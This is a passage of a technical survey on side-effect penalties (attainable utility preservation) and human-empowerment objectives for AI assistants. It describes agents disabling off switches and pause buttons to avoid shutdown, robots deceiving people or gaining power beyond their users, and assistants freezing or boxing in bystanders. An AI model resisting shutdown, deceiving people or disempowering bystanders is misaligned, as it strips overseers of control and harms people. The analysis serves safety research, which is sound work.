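Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced bits with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. The agent doesn't pursue these, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅).

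R is the task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s,a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i if it took action a and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A factory robot might have two auxiliary rewards, one for making widgets and one for a clean floor, and be able to achieve 10 on each if it does nothing. A shortcut that breaks the widget machine lowers the first to 2 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is λ × 8/20, or 0.27 at the default λ of 0.67, so the robot takes the shortcut only if it gains more than that. The penalty also applies to actions that *raise* what the robot could achieve. This matters most for shutdown, because a robot that expects to be switched off could achieve far more by hiding, and a penalty on losses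 alone would not apply to that.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The table compares it with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP, one-step comparison | AUP with planning |
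|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling its off switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to be broken | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

None of the auxiliary rewards described crates, people or switches, yet as few as five random ones prevented the side effect with the crate. Protecting the agent's ability to do arbitrary things apparently protects much of what the designer cares about, at least in worlds this small. The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues expect would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and a two-sided penalty.

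The failure in the fourth column comes from delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. The planning version avoids this by using a model to compare what happens several steps later if the agent keeps doing nothing. This requires an accurate world model and rollouts that run past the moment of shutdown, so a planner with a shorter horizon would fail in the same way.

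Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. And λ can't be too small or too large. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every attainable utility drops to zero and the agent gets 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this doesn't rule out a single catastrophic one.

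AUP measures what the *agent* could achieve, so it protects people only when their interests happen to overlap with the auxiliary rewards. The alternative is to measure people's control directly.

### Assistants that increase a person's control

Salge and Polani's 2017 proposal combines three quantities. The person's empowerment stands for protection, the robot's own for self-preservation, and human-to-robot transfer empowerment for responsiveness. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, so it is zero for a robot whose state never changes in response to its user.

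Most later work has kept only the person's empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to guess what its user wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a robot that opens doors because the person can then reach more places, wherever they are heading. Because empowerment takes a lot of computation, they replaced it with a proxy that takes less, based on how widely the final states of random rollouts are spread. They believe theirs was the first method of this kind to work with real users. As expected, it did not outperform an assistant that was told the goal.

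In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work from images. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment. It learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that doesn't, and its reward is the log of the first divided by the second. If a dish ends up on the counter with probability 0.8 given what the person just did, but only 0.2 on average over the person's possible actions, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

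They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The scores are task rewards:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

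Neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat random behaviour in any kitchen, so the comparison with the random assistant is more informative. The new method beat it by 21% to 40%. In one episode, the new method's assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Finishing the second pot might have been quicker, but following the partner's lead gave the partner's choice more influence over what happened.

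Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires observing the person's actions, and that it could go wrong if the assistant can restrict its own observations. They didn't test the method with real people.

#### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the model got wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops when there is a decision to make.

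They trained it on code that people had already written, without asking anyone for feedback:

1. Pick a random point in a program.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text that the programmer wrote next.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total surprise, −log₂ of its probability, stays below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

With a threshold of 4 bits, the assistant would learn to suggest 26 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row if each had a probability of 0.9. It would stop before a token with a probability of 1/32, which alone adds 5 bits.

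In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, this nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems, on average, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also reports a study with 18 people. Participants preferred the new assistant 78% of the time (p = 0.015) and accepted its suggestions 31% more often than those of a strong baseline. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

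The figures are consistent with 14 of 18 people preferring the assistant, and the chance of at least 14 heads in 18 coin tosses is 1.5%. This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that people like this assistant. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because the training measures how predictable the text is, not how many options the programmer has after a suggestion. Ellis and colleagues connect the two mathematically under certain assumptions, but a designer unfamiliar with empowerment might also have thought of stopping when the model's predictions are uncertain.

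### Is empowering people enough?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, bases his case for this approach on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal calls for the same means. If so, people's long-term goals call for those means too, whatever the goals are. An AI that increases humanity's power to shape the future would therefore serve those goals without having to learn them. Short-term wants need separate treatment, but Cannell expects them to be easier to learn.

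Critics reply that people want things other than options. An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. People don't want an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason.

Cannell accepts that caring about the long term favours saving, and suggests matching the AI's discount rate to people's own. This would help when someone chooses between spending now and having more to spend later. It wouldn't help someone who holds the one-way island ticket. Using the ticket ends their empowerment, so keeping it scores higher at any discount rate.

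An assistant couldn't lock the person in, since that would remove the options. But it could persuade the person each day to wait another day, because potential empowerment doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the options. Effective empowerment would be zero for a person who always waited, but also for one who had always known which island to go to, so it is higher for people who are hard to predict.

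I think the critics are right about the unqualified claim. Giving someone more power is a good way to help when you don't know their plans, which is roughly the coding assistant's position. Once the person wants to carry out those plans, it is a poor substitute for knowing what they are.

### When one person's helper gets in another's way

All of these assistants have a single user. In the grid experiments of Yang and colleagues, helping that user often reduced a bystander's control. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, got a point, and received a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learned either to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

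The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander had less effective empowerment over the episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
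| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference, the usual alternative to empowerment, has the worst figure. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less to gain by stopping those movements. This may not hold for an assistant with a better model of the bystander.

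The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there. The percentages count any loss, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lose control but not how much.

In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. Weighting the two people equally was also a design choice. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

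### A fair measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham address both complaints, that measuring empowerment in bits doesn't account for goals and that an agent helping one person can hurt another. They proposed an objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The robot doesn't know anyone's actual goal, but it has a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave, mistakes included, if they had each one.

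For each person h and goal g, let C be the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ above 1,

where the sum runs over possible goals. At ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0, so the measure prefers a few reliable options to many doubtful ones. Because C reflects what people would really do, it registers the scrambled interface that empowerment misses. It also favours working doors over the toggle board, provided the designer's list of goals doesn't include every pattern of switches.

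The next step combines people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

A larger ξ gives more weight to whoever has the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away the first person's last choice, that person's term alone becomes 1, so no amount of power for the second person can make up for the loss.

In larger groups, this protection needs a larger ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that it holds when up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, each starting with 1 bit, stand to gain. At ξ = 1, raising two others from 1 bit to a little over 2 is enough to justify taking someone's last choice. Protecting one person against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that value, a person with one bit less than another counts about a million times as much, so the robot would attend almost only to the least powerful people.

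The last step combines times and chances:

L = −log₂ 𝔼 (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ.

With η and ρ above zero, the robot's objective penalises both uneven power over time and uncertainty. For one person at a single moment, with all exponents equal to 1, the even gamble between 128 options and no choice is worth about 0.99 bits, while eight safe options are worth 3. The robot would take the gamble only if the chance of getting 128 options were above 88%, compared with 43% for an agent that maximises average empowerment.

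The robot maximises L only softly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the value of L, in bits, that it expects after the action. At β = 5, an action that is one bit better is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the world model may be wrong and their measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power that a full maximiser would sacrifice.

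#### What the robot would do

They derive several kinds of behaviour from small models.

A robot that offers a person a menu will set the number of options at k ≈ (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. With b = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six, whereas an empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible. A person with this b would pick the option they wanted only 60% of the time from six options, compared with 88% from two, so calling the menu "not overwhelming" understates how much harder it makes the choice.

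The robot asks the person to confirm an order before carrying it out. If people make a mistake 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, one confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly. Delay also leaves the person with a choice for longer, which is a mild form of the problem with the island ticket. The robot eventually obeys, because a person whose orders it never carried out couldn't attain the goals behind them.

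The agent will commit in advance to responding to commands in particular ways, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

**Off switches.** The robot will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help and so, by its own calculation, leave people with less power. It may disable the pause button too if it estimates that its help is valuable enough or that people will press the buttons often enough.

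Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour that they find harder to judge. The robot might do research that only it can understand and so gain more power than the people it serves. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate.

There is little experimental evidence for the approach. In the 2025 version, a robot in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated person could pass. It did this in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The 2026 version is purely theoretical. It calls for independent attempts to break the approach, partly because a robot with a convenient but wrong model of people could calculate that it was empowering them when it wasn't.

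### When the agent also has a bonus for its own control

Attainable utility preservation penalises the agent when its abilities change, while an empowerment bonus adds reward at every step afterwards. For example, a master key that is available only now might double what the agent could achieve on every auxiliary reward and permanently give it 3 more bits of empowerment. Taking the key incurs a single penalty of λ. With a bonus of β points per bit at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, the extra bonus adds up to about 297β. If λ is 0.67, the agent takes the key when β is above roughly 0.0023. Raising λ enough would prevent this, but if λ is above 1, the agent may no longer finish tasks that are worth 1 point and end the episode.

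Adding a term for people's empowerment, as Salge and Polani proposed, raises the problem of how to weigh a person's bits against a machine's, since a machine can have far more. If both count equally, a robot would take a person's last 3 bits, leaving them with no choices, to get the panel of 300 switches. Counting the robot as one more person in Heitzig and Potham's formula would give its extra bits almost no weight, but it would also protect the robot's last choice as strongly as a person's, making it hard to justify shutting the robot down.

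The off switch is the hardest case. An agent with 10 bits of empowerment and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step gains about 497 points by disabling the switch. If the switch gives a person one bit for as long as the agent is running, the person loses about 50 points when it is disabled. To keep the switch working, the designer would have to weight the person's bits ten times as heavily as the agent's.

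Even that assumes the agent helps no one. If its assistance gives the person more than about one extra bit, the person's total empowerment is also higher with the switch disabled, because the help lasts longer. Both terms then favour disabling the switch, so no choice of weights between them will protect it.
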